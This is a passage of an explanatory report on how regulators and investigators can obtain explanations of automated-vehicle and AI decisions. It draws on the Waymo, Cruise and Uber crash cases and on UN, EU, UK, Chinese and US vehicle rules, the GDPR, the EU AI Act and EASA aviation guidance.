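Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped. Compared with those drivers, the Waymo car did nothing unusual, and it had at least stopped before passing. Texas law is a better foil than the other drivers' behavior because it requires drivers to remain stopped.

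The NTSB later added another Austin incident, on 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the full report to take 12 to 24 months.

NHTSA has begun to examine whether the recall worked. It opened a review of 2,895 vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

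A recall implies that the cars would have stayed stopped with the new software, a counterfactual that regulators can test on the road. The later incidents suggest that the update did not remove every cause, but they do not show that it had no effect, because the period after the update may be longer and the number of cars and reports may have changed. NHTSA also has to examine the causes individually, because a software fix for one fault might do nothing about a remote employee's mistake like the one in the January incident.

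### How an auditor can test an explanation

An auditor can test a company's explanation by changing one condition and running the system again. Take the claim that the Cruise car moved off because its software recorded a side impact. A full test would involve several runs:

1. Run the original software on the recorded inputs. If the simulated car does not move off, the auditor has to find out why before trusting any other result.
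2. Change only the recorded impact from side to front. If the explanation is right, the car should now stay put.
3. Restore the side impact and correct only the map. If the car stays put again, the map error was also necessary for the movement.
4. Change something that supposedly made no difference, such as whether the software recognised a pedestrian. The car should still move off.
5. Repeat the tests with slightly different speeds and positions, in case the result depends on one exact reconstruction.

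The Tempe crash shows why the auditor should also change some conditions in pairs. If a driving model starts from random noise, as Alpamayo does, the auditor needs to reuse the same noise or compare many runs.

How far an auditor can get depends on access. The Cruise crash gives a good idea of what each kind of material adds.

| Material | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|
| The video shown to journalists | The Nissan hit the pedestrian first |
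| The full 45-second video | The Cruise car stopped, then moved off and dragged her |
| The car's logs | The software recorded a side impact and tried to pull over |
| Design documents and interviews | Why a side impact leads to pulling over, and where the car may stop |
| Software the auditor can run | Whether correcting the impact or the map alone would have kept the car still |

Exponent spent several days at Cruise examining the recorded data frame by frame in Cruise's viewing tool, and relied on the company's documents and staff to understand the software. It reported that it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the design. Cruise said Exponent's findings agreed with its own internal analysis, but this agreement is less reassuring because the two did not work from separate evidence.

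Investigators often have separate evidence of a car's movements. In Tempe, the NTSB compared Uber's data with recordings from Volvo's factory-fitted equipment and found that they matched on how the car had moved. But Volvo's equipment did not record how Uber's software had classified the woman, so that part of the timeline depends on Uber's data. Uber and Volvo each had an employee in the NTSB group that examined the automation. This gave the investigators access to people who understood the systems, but it also made independent checks more valuable.

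The same investigators also had to check the operator's explanation. She told them that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet had recorded no interaction for the previous 19 minutes, and the video showed her looking down towards where she had put her phone.

A University of York project page uses the Tempe crash to argue that explanations generated by a car could serve as evidence in an investigation. Investigators would have to check these explanations as carefully as other evidence, since Uber's software could have faithfully reported that it kept going because it had classified an object as stationary and outside its lane.

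## What road-vehicle rules require

Suppose the company behind the braking car sells it in Europe, Britain, China and the United States. After the crash, it may owe the authorities a great deal of information, but almost none of it has to explain why the car braked rather than changed lane. Vehicle rules can impose five kinds of duty:

- to record what the system did
- to report crashes and other events to an authority
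- to argue, with evidence, that the system is safe
- to inform the people who use it
- to explain why it made a particular decision

Road-vehicle rules now commonly include duties to record, report, argue that the system is safe and inform users. The closest they come to requiring an explanation of a decision is a short clause in the EU's rules on recorded data.

### The UN rules of June 2026

A UN forum approved the global rules in two versions on 24 June 2026, because countries cooperate on vehicle standards under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement built around governments approving each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

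Neither version took effect at once. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation 185, which will then enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. The GTR is not binding until a country adopts it. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory should begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and should give written reasons if it finds it cannot.

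GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules depend less on pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring. A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to control risk, from development through use on the road. The safety case must show that a particular automated driving system (ADS) is free from unreasonable risk. In-service monitoring requires the manufacturer to keep checking the cars after sale, investigate problems and report them.

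The reasons in a safety case are mostly the engineers' reasons for designing the system as they did. In comments to NHTSA on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, complained that safety cases would reveal the rationale behind safety-critical engineering decisions. Investigators would often find that rationale useful. A safety case written before the Tempe crash would probably have had to justify Uber's one-second braking delay, but it could not have shown which rule had held back the brakes on a particular night.

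The rules also include requirements for how an ADS must behave, which an investigator can use as foils. Sidley quotes a clause in the draft GTR under which an ADS must aim to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. Uber's car was designed not to brake hard if doing so would only make a collision less severe, so an investigator could now ask why it did not brake hard and cite a rule under which it should have.

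Under another clause, the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision". The Alliance objected that no driver could guarantee this, given hidden objects, unpredictable road users and the distance a car needs to stop. The clause would also be hard to apply to the braking car. The car behind would not have hit it if the braking car had kept going, but most people would excuse braking for a pedestrian, and fewer would excuse it for a swinging van door. An authority would need to know which one the car had braked for before deciding whether it was at fault.

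### What the UN recorder keeps

The UN rules require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Chen and Hynd (2025) point out in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that ordinary crash recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not deploy them, so the most serious crashes for people outside the car can leave no record.

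GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes a recorder that keeps a time-stamped list of events, such as someone switching the ADS on or off, the car leaving its operational design domain, or the system falling back to a safe stop. The recorder also keeps continuous measurements, including the car's motion and sensor data, around a triggering event such as a collision.

That series includes visual images. The draft had not specified whether manufacturers must record them, and in April 2026 the responsible group agreed to mark this "Mandatory", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The recorder must keep images from seven seconds before the event until seven seconds after it.

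This window would have covered the whole Tempe timeline, which began 5.6 seconds before impact. In seven seconds, a car travelling at 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo car near the school in Santa Monica, covers up to about 175 feet. The images would therefore probably show the end of the school zone, 40 feet back, but might not show the point at which the software selected that speed.

Sidley reports that manufacturers must also supply information for interpreting the data. For example, a log might record an object as "class 4, confidence 0.6", which an investigator cannot interpret without knowing that class 4 is a bicycle. The manufacturer's key would show how the software classified the object, but not why the planner ranked one action above another.

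Investigators also need access to the data. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, whether they are stored in the car or elsewhere. The Alliance complained that the draft provided for access by "authorized entities" without defining them or stating what legal process they would have to follow. The pedestrian, the cyclist and the driver behind the braking car all have an interest in its data, but it is not obvious that any of them would qualify as authorized entities.

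### The EU's "reason for the occurrence"

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The regulation lists 17 occurrences that an automated driving system must record, including the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision, a system failure and a request to a remote operator. For each one, the vehicle must store the date, time, position, software version and "Reason for the occurrence, as appropriate".

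The braking car might leave a record like this:

| Time | Occurrence | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 08:14:31 | Emergency operation starts | Pedestrian in path |
| 08:14:33 | Collision detected | Impact from behind |
| 08:14:34 | Minimal risk manoeuvre starts | Collision |
| 08:14:36 | Minimal risk condition reached | Car stationary |

*A minimal risk manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill in the safest available place.*

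The reason in the top row explains why the car braked rather than carried on, which is what the driver behind wants to know, but not why it braked rather than changed lane, which is the engineer's question. The list includes the start, end and abandonment of a lane change, but not a lane change that the planner considered and rejected, which therefore leaves no entry.

The record would have been more informative if the car had made the worse decision to start moving left, then turned back because of the cyclist. It would then have had to record an abandoned lane change, and the reason might have been "left lane occupied". That is a contrastive explanation of why the car returned to its lane rather than completing the manoeuvre.

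The clause does not specify how detailed a reason must be or when one is "appropriate", so a code meaning "collision risk" might be enough. It also does not require the manufacturer to show that the recorded reason is faithful. A planner that follows explicit rules can fairly easily record a faithful reason by logging the rule that applied. A neural network has no such rule to log, so separate software might have to supply the reason, and that software could be wrong about what the network had responded to.

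Another weakness is that the recorded times need only be accurate to within a second. Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash depended on an interval of about half a second, which these time stamps could not resolve. The record would still show the order of events, which the regulation requires it to preserve even when several events share a time stamp.

Some investigators may see only part of the record. If a car has an ordinary crash recorder, an investigator must be able to retrieve the ADS entries for at least the last 30 seconds along with the crash data. The clause on this extract mentions the label for each occurrence but not the reason.

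A car also cannot record a collision it has not detected or a person it is not tracking, so a record of the Cruise software's reasons would have omitted the pedestrian underneath the car.

Recording the software version may be as useful as recording the reason, because an auditor testing an explanation by changing one condition and rerunning the system has to use the software that was in the car at the time. The auditor also needs the system's inputs, but the EU's list of occurrences does not include a full copy of the sensor data.

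### A careful driver as the foil

Chen and Hynd's study describes a way for an investigator to judge a car's driving without knowing why its planner chose as it did. The UK's Department for Transport commissioned their employer, the British transport research company TRL, to advise on what the DSSAD should contain. The department submitted the results to the UN group drafting the list of contents.

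They began with the data available in an automated vehicle and worked with crash investigators to decide which items a recorder must capture and which are only desirable. For each essential item, they drafted a specification that balanced its value to an investigation against the burden of recording it. They then checked international standards and design practice to confirm that cars could supply the data. Finally, they described plausible incidents to show why each item was necessary, and developed a framework for using the data to judge how safely the system had behaved.

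The data cover the car's surroundings, faults in its systems, the operator's inputs, and the braking and signalling that the automated driving system (ADS) initiates. They are meant to show what happened and how the ADS responded, so that an investigator can compare what the car did with what it should have done. Under the framework, investigators also look for inconsistencies between what the ADS intended, what the car did and what the manufacturer had claimed in its safety case.

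If the record also shows what the ADS perceived, this comparison can help to locate a fault without any data from inside the planner. In the case of the braking car, an investigator would reason roughly as follows:

| What the record shows | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| The car did not perceive the pedestrian | Perception |
| It perceived the pedestrian but did not request braking | Planning |
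| It requested braking but did not slow down | Control or the brakes |
| It perceived the pedestrian, requested braking promptly and slowed down | None of these, unless it should have slowed earlier |

The law supplies the foil, which is the expected behaviour. The draft GTR requires an ADS to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The car meets the standard if such a driver would have braked too, but not if such a driver would have slowed down before reaching the van. The investigator can decide this without examining how the planner compared its options.

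This is a sensible way to judge the driving, but it helps an engineer less with repairs. In the earlier cost table, a wrong estimate of the lane-change risk or a badly chosen weight could produce the same request to brake. An engineer might not be able to tell which error occurred from a record of perception and requests, so the manufacturer would have to rerun the planner to find out.

There are practical reasons to leave planning data out of a recorder. Companies design planners very differently, and some driving models have no separate planner, so it would be hard to list planning data that every car could supply. Perception data can be hard to specify for the same reason in an end-to-end network. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) shows that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK were still proposing changes to the text on "detected objects" in February 2026.

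The ITU (2022) also judges driving by its results, in a data protocol for monitoring automated driving after the event. The protocol is meant to monitor real-time decision-making, but it concentrates on the system's outputs and their outcomes. For example, a near miss is counted regardless of the planner's reasons.

The careful driver is a rather vague foil. The Alliance objected that the draft did not define this driver's performance or explain how a company should show that its system matched it. It recommended measurable criteria for particular scenarios. Until regulators agree on such criteria, a company can propose its own version of the careful driver, as Waymo did when its model estimated how a fully attentive human would have fared in Santa Monica. A regulator then has to examine the company's model of the human as closely as the car's record.

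Chen and Hynd also expect the recorder to help settle liability. If it shows that the ADS was in control, they write, the manufacturer would be liable and the person in the driving seat would not. In Great Britain, liability would fall on the Authorised Self-Driving Entity, the company responsible for how an approved vehicle drives. A court could then establish who was responsible for the driving without an explanation of the planner's choice. It might still need one to decide whether the ADS had driven badly, because the ADS could have been in control and driven well.

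### Foils in the EU's driving requirements

Some EU requirements are more specific than the careful-driver standard. An ADS must show "anticipatory behaviour" towards pedestrians and cyclists, including those hidden from view. In the parked-van example, an investigator can cite this rule when asking why the car did not slow down before reaching the van, and the manufacturer cannot reply only that the pedestrian was hidden until the last moment.

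After a crash, the EU rules require the car to aim to stop and to stay stopped until its own checks, or an operator, confirm that it can operate safely. The Cruise car might still have moved under these rules, because a car that has not detected a person underneath it could pass its own checks. The draft GTR was stricter and required the car to remain stationary unless a road safety agent directed it to move. The Alliance replied that help may take a long time to arrive in many parts of the United States. An investigator would use a different foil under each rule to ask why the car moved, and under the EU rules a company might justify the movement by showing that the car had passed its checks.

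Before approval, EU manufacturers must also provide what the regulation calls a "general explanation" of how the design keeps the ADS safe when there are faults, disturbances or conditions outside its domain. They must describe how they tested the system, interpret the results, state their uncertainty and declare that the system is free of unreasonable risk. All of this concerns the design as a whole, so an authority could read it all and not know what the car would do if a cyclist were in the next lane, unless the manufacturer had selected that scenario.

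### Reports to authorities

Reports after a crash can come closer to explaining a choice. According to the Alliance, the draft GTR requires manufacturers to report on their fleets' performance, analyse occurrences and determine root causes. A root cause answers a why-question, although the manufacturer may be free to choose the foil. In the Zoox recall, "over-cautious" braking and a wrongly anticipated collision explained different contrasts, and a report could accurately give one explanation and omit the other.

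The draft required companies to report injuries that needed medical attention, which the Alliance said could include a person going to a pharmacy for a bandage. The Alliance also objected to counting every crash after which the car needs towing, because minor damage to a sensor can leave an automated car undrivable. Both objections seem fair if the aim is to identify the worst crashes, but minor crashes can be very informative for someone trying to understand how a planner behaves, as Uber's 37 earlier crashes and incidents might have been.

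UN officials have been preparing a guidance document with templates for these reports. It cannot add obligations, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A template could include a field for the alternative that the manufacturer used for comparison when it determined the root cause. This would add little work, since finding a cause already involves some comparison.

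The United States relies on company reports for much of the oversight that Europe carries out through approval. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems, and manufacturers must also send the agency early-warning data and notify it of safety defects. The Alliance wants any American version of the UN rules to reuse these reports so that companies do not have to report the same crash twice.

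None of these reports automatically explains a planner's choice, but NHTSA can follow them up. When it investigated the Waymo cars that passed school buses, it asked how Waymo had designed the software to follow school-bus laws. American regulators obtain explanations mostly by asking for them during an investigation. This lets them choose the question, but only for events they decide to investigate.

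### Information for passengers

Passengers are entitled to less under the EU rules, which require "adequate information" for occupants where safe operation depends on it or there is a hazard. The car must alert them to major failures and signal that it is about to make a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the design includes remote operators, passengers must be able to call one over an audiovisual link.

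The UN rules require immediate feedback when someone tries to switch on an automated feature, so that nobody wrongly believes the car is driving itself. If a car has manual controls, its display must also give access to data on when the feature was on or off. The Alliance worried that the draft would also put location data on the display, where other people who use the car might see them.

These are all facts about the state of the car. A passenger thrown forward by the braking would learn that the car was stopping and perhaps that an emergency manoeuvre had begun. These provisions don't entitle the passenger to know why the car did not change lane, though they might get an answer if they reached a remote operator who could see the recording.

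### The rules compared

| Jurisdiction | Main duties | Recipient | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Manage safety, argue a safety case, monitor, report and record | Approval authorities | End of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of parties object |
| GTR 26 | Largely the same | Authorities in countries that adopt it | Adopted June 2026; binding only through national law |
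| European Union | Record occurrences and some reasons; demonstrate safety; inform occupants | Approval authorities; occupants | 2022; valet-parking rules from March 2026 |
| Great Britain | An authorised company answers for the driving; investigators will need incident data | Government and incident investigators | Act passed in 2024; detailed rules unfinished in May 2025 |
| China | Based on the GTR draft, with more detail | National authorities | Standard published 30 July 2026 |
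| United States, federal | Report crashes and defects; self-certify vehicles | NHTSA | Crash-reporting order since 2021 |
| United States, states | Obtain permits and meet conditions for testing, which vary | State agencies | Varies |

The EU's system is the most developed of these, but it long limited manufacturers to registering 1,500 vehicles of each type in the EU per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for lifting this limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. It added tests for that use but did not change the list of recorded occurrences or its clause on reasons. The EU AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to rules like these.

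Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 depends heavily on later regulations. Chen and Hynd expected these to set up systems for approving vehicles and for authorising the companies responsible for them, including operators of vehicles with nobody in charge on board. They argued that Britain should have a clear and tested specification for incident data before such vehicles go into service. The British and UN rules should fit together fairly well, because the British government helped to shape both.

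China's standard, GB 44721-2026, came out on the day the UN sent its notice about Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a Chinese delegate had told the UN working party in January that the national rules built on the GTR draft and added more detailed provisions. A manufacturer can probably reuse much of its safety case for one market in the other, but may need extra evidence for China.

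The United States is the least likely to copy the UN text. Federal safety standards must be objective, and a requirement to present a convincing argument is hard to state as a measurement. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not write the GTR into its regulations, though the GTR may influence what American officials regard as good evidence. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace the various state rules with a clearer federal framework.

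### Why regulators avoid prescribing how a car decides

Regulators and manufacturers both favour technology-neutral rules, which specify what a car must achieve and leave the method open. NHTSA's *Request for Comment on Vestigial Vehicle Safety Regulations* (2026) sought to identify old requirements that hinder such rules, on the grounds that these requirements can raise costs, restrict design and delay new technology. The draft GTR also required no particular technology, which makes it easier for countries with different legal systems to use.

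The EU's valet-parking tests show how neutrality works in practice. A tester places an object in the car's path, for example behind a curve or near the top of a ramp, and checks that the car stops. The tester then removes the object and checks that the car continues. The same test can be used for a rule-based planner or a neural network, and it doesn't require an explanation of why the car stopped.

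A duty to explain choices could easily break this neutrality. If the law required every car to list the options it had rejected and how it had scored them, a company with a readable planner could comply at once, while a company with an end-to-end network might have to redesign its system. Rudin would probably welcome this. Because an explanation is a poor reason to accept more crashes, a regulator would have to be sure that the readable system was at least as safe.

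The Alliance's other objections concern documents in general, but they would apply to explanations too. It argues that extensive documentation can freeze a design and slow improvements, since engineers have to update the documents whenever they change the software. It wants strict protection for trade secrets. It also fears that American courts would let plaintiffs obtain a manufacturer's safety cases, reports and recorder data, and it asks for rules to stop plaintiffs from using internal safety analyses as admissions.

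The fear of lawsuits is a serious concern because engineers may stop writing down their doubts if they expect them to be read out in court. But it is also an argument for better explanations. The company already knows, or can find out, what its planner would have done if the lane had been free. If the law protects that analysis from disclosure too strongly, the injured person can't check the company's account.

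### The case for a duty to explain

Supporters of explanation duties usually start from what people need after something goes wrong. The Law Commission, which reviewed the law on automated vehicles for the UK government, quoted advice that automated decisions should be explainable after an incident. A record can show that a car perceived a cyclist and braked, but showing that it would have changed lane if the cyclist had not been there takes further analysis. Without a duty to explain, the company decides whether to do that analysis and what to compare.

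The Cruise case is probably their best example. If the company had been required to answer the regulators' own question, which was why the car moved off rather than stayed still, it would have found it harder to focus on the first impact.

However, a badly drafted duty to explain could do harm. If a car only had to give a reason, a manufacturer could comply by adding a language model that produced plausible sentences. Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons were often unreliable, and the meaning of ORION's stated reasons hardly affected its driving. A regulator that accepted such text as an explanation might be worse off than one that had only the recorder data, because it would have a confident answer and less reason to keep investigating.

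A duty could probably be written to avoid both this problem and the loss of neutrality. The regulator would name the foil, and the company would have to rerun its software to show which change in the scene would have led to that alternative. A network with no list of options could also be tested this way. The company would have to keep the exact software version and enough of the inputs to repeat the decision, which would cost more than storing flags and 14 seconds of images. It could give the results to the regulator in confidence, which would address at least some of the concern about trade secrets.

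Regulators still have little evidence that contrastive explanations would improve investigations, since experiments on explanations have mostly tested passengers and online volunteers. That may be a good reason not to require a full contrastive explanation of every crash yet, but it is a weaker reason to let companies discard the data needed for one, because nobody can recover the data later.

The UN group has a chance to reconsider. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it has agreed to do more work on the DSSAD, with proposed amendments due by the end of October 2027 and a final deadline a year later.

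## What European AI, data and aviation law requires

Unlike vehicle rules, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of a particular automated decision. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own point of view and demand that a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) supports these rights by entitling the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

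That phrase could cover anything from a one-line summary to the full source code. The EU's highest court narrowed its meaning in February 2025, in a dispute about a phone contract.

### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) case began when a mobile operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment rated her credit standing as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which did not fit the refusal. When the Austrian data-protection authority ordered the company to explain further, the company argued that its methods were a trade secret.

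A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company owed her. The expert wanted it to disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

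The Court of Justice ruled that the company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling of this kind, the Court added, the Viennese court could decide that it was enough to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

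A simple scoring rule shows what such an answer might look like. Suppose a company gives 10 points for each year at the current address and 1 point for each €100 of monthly income, and requires 50 points to pass. Someone with two years at her address and an income of €2,400 scores 44. The company could tell her that she would have passed with another €600 a month, or after one more year at the same address, without showing her the formula. Wachter and colleagues had proposed this sort of counterfactual explanation.

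The Court offered this as an option for the national judges and did not specify which variations a company should report. Barocas and colleagues showed, in the case of American lenders, that this choice matters. An applicant cannot act on the statement "Had you been ten years older, you would have been accepted", but it could be very useful for contesting the decision, which the Court held is one of the main purposes of the information.

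The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. CK had received one result while the operator apparently acted on another. The Court ruled that if the Viennese court confirmed this, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference. That explanation would address a bi-factual contrast, since both results existed. However, the contrast arose from the facts of her dispute, and the Court did not impose a general duty to compare a decision with an alternative.

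Austrian law had generally blocked access whenever it would reveal a business secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A company that claims secrecy must instead give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

### Why this right seldom reaches a braking car

An automated car brakes without human involvement, and braking that injures people surely affects them significantly. The difficulty is mostly with the data, because the GDPR gives rights to people whose personal data a company processes, and the Court suggested varying those data.

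In the braking example, the driver behind has the strongest complaint, but the planner may have decided to brake without using any information about that driver. The cyclist's position affected the decision by keeping the car from changing lane, but the cyclist was unharmed.

A pedestrian hit by an autonomous car has a plausible argument that the car profiled her. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's location or movements, which is roughly what a car does when it forecasts whether a person will step into the road. She might therefore ask how a different position or walking speed would have changed the forecast. The company could reply that it tracked an unidentified figure for two seconds and evaluated nothing personal about her. The company would probably win, because the GDPR's recital on automated decisions gives online credit applications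 and recruitment as examples, but the judgment does not deal with cars.

Even a successful request would be of little help to an investigator. The explanation would go to the pedestrian and concern her own data, so it need not cover the parked van, the wet road or how heavily the planner weighted delay. The Court's phrase "a different result" also does not specify the foil, which hardly matters for a refused credit applicant but matters for a car with several alternatives to braking.

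The right fits some other decisions by the same companies much better. For example, if a robotaxi operator automatically closed a passenger's account because of a risk score, the passenger could probably ask what would have changed the score.

### What the AI Act requires, and for whom

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies whether or not a system uses personal data. Most of its duties concern two groups of high-risk AI systems. Article 6(1) covers AI in products subject to the safety laws listed in Annex I, and Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and setting priorities for emergency calls. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

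Three of its articles look relevant to explanations. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording of two of them:

- **Article 13** requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that helps to explain its output.
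- **Article 14** requires that people can oversee the system effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to interpret its output, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it safely.

A provider whose system cannot explain its output could presumably leave explanation capabilities out of the instructions, as long as deployers had some other way to interpret the output. If Article 13 applied to robotaxis, it would achieve little if the same company built and ran the fleet, because the company would be informing itself. Article 13 does not require providers to inform passengers or injured people.

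Article 14 comes closer to a contrastive question. Someone deciding whether to override an output has to compare it with an alternative, such as changing lanes instead of braking. But the article requires only that the overseer can make and carry out this decision, not that the system explain why it produced that output rather than the alternative.

Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives individuals a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

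Suppose an ambulance dispatcher gives a call low priority on the advice of an AI system, and the patient's condition gets worse. The patient could ask what part the system played and what the decision was mainly based on. An answer such as "the system rated the call as low priority because the caller reported no chest pain, and the dispatcher agreed" might well be enough. It would suggest why the call did not get high priority, but the article does not require the deployer to test whether reporting chest pain would have changed the rating.

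The right in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, and it excludes those in point 2 of that annex, which are safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that controls traffic lights is one of the few items in Annex III that can cause a car crash, but it could be classed as high-risk and still fall outside Article 86.

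The second limit is that the deployer must have based the decision on the system's output. This condition fits a dispatcher who follows a system's advice better than a car that brakes by itself. Finally, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to AlgoSoc's legal commentary, this refers mainly to the GDPR, which covers decisions made by computer alone, so the AI Act adds most where a person makes the final decision.

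### Why cars and aircraft fall outside these articles

Even without those limits, none of the three articles would apply directly to an automated car or an aircraft, because the EU's main laws on both are in Section B of Annex I. That section lists laws for sectors that already had their own approval systems. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu also includes civil aviation security and two- and three-wheeled vehicles among the Section B categories.

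Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in these products from nearly all of the AI Act. The provisions that still apply are mainly the classification rule, a provision on testing in real-world conditions and a group of final articles, most of which amend other laws. Under some of those amendments, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles, so those requirements may eventually influence the type-approval rules for automated cars.

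The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put more products in this position. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes how they moved machinery into Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must carry over include those on transparency, oversight and logs, but not Article 86. A worker injured by an automated warehouse truck would therefore gain no right to an explanation from this change.

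The amendments also postponed much of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

| Provision | Systems | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Annex I products, except those in Section B | 2 August 2028 |
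| Article 86 | Annex III uses, except point 2 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 108 | Future aviation rules | 27 July 2026 |

It is uncertain when the right to an explanation in Article 86 will take effect. The amending text on EUR-Lex postpones the classification rules and requirements for high-risk systems but does not mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter and so keeps the Act's general application date. However, a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027, and that the right therefore covers no systems before then.

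If a high-risk system is on the market before the Act's start date for such systems, the Act generally applies to its operators only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private lender that keeps using an unchanged scoring model might therefore avoid Article 86 for years, although its customers could still rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

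### How the requirements reach aviation

The AI Act affects aircraft through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic law on civil aviation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 108*). When the Commission adopts aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. The 2026 amendments added the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation law.

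Chapter III, Section 2 contains Articles 13 and 14, so their requirements on interpretation and oversight should influence aviation rules. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so Article 108 does not bring it into those rules. A passenger hurt when an aircraft manoeuvred suddenly would have no right under Article 108 to learn why, and neither would the pilot. "Take into account" is also weaker than "apply". According to the recitals to the 2026 amendments, the Commission should respect the technical features of aviation and not interfere with the sector's existing authorities and approval procedures.

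The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, is responsible for turning this into detailed rules. It was working on explainability before the AI Act became law.

### EASA's two kinds of explainability

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2, published in March 2024, defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results. The information must come with "the appropriate level of detail" and "appropriate timing". An explanation is one piece of that information.

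What is appropriate depends on who needs it, so the paper separates two kinds:

| | Development and post-operation | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers, certifiers, maintenance staff and safety investigators | Flight crew and air traffic controllers |
| What it is for | Linking inputs to outputs, finding the model's limits, errors and biases, and supporting certification and accident investigation | Building trust, anticipating what the system will do and understanding its actions or decisions |
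| Level of detail | Very detailed, including the system's inner workings | Suited to the operation and to the user's expertise |

Investigators are therefore in the same category as engineers, though the two may want different foils. An engineer might compare a landing aid's output with an earlier version's, while an investigator compares it with the output that would have kept the aircraft on the runway.

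The definition addresses faithfulness better than most legal texts do. It concerns how the application produces its results, so a convincing explanation of why a result was sensible should not satisfy it. The aim of building trust is more doubtful, since experiments suggest that people can trust a system more without understanding it better. EASA (2026) later warned, in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, that operators may trust an AI system too much as well as too little.

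How much explanation a crew needs also depends on how much authority the system has. At Level 1, AI assists people, who make and carry out the decisions. At Level 2, it can choose and perform actions while a person oversees it and can override it. Level 3 systems have full authority, with a person monitoring remotely at Level 3A and nobody involved at Level 3B. Because nobody receives an operational explanation at Level 3B, the records for investigators become much more important.

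EASA expects more than explanations. The paper also introduces "learning assurance", meaning planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the model will work on data not used in training. A certifier could accept a landing aid on such evidence without knowing why the aid selected one descent path over another.

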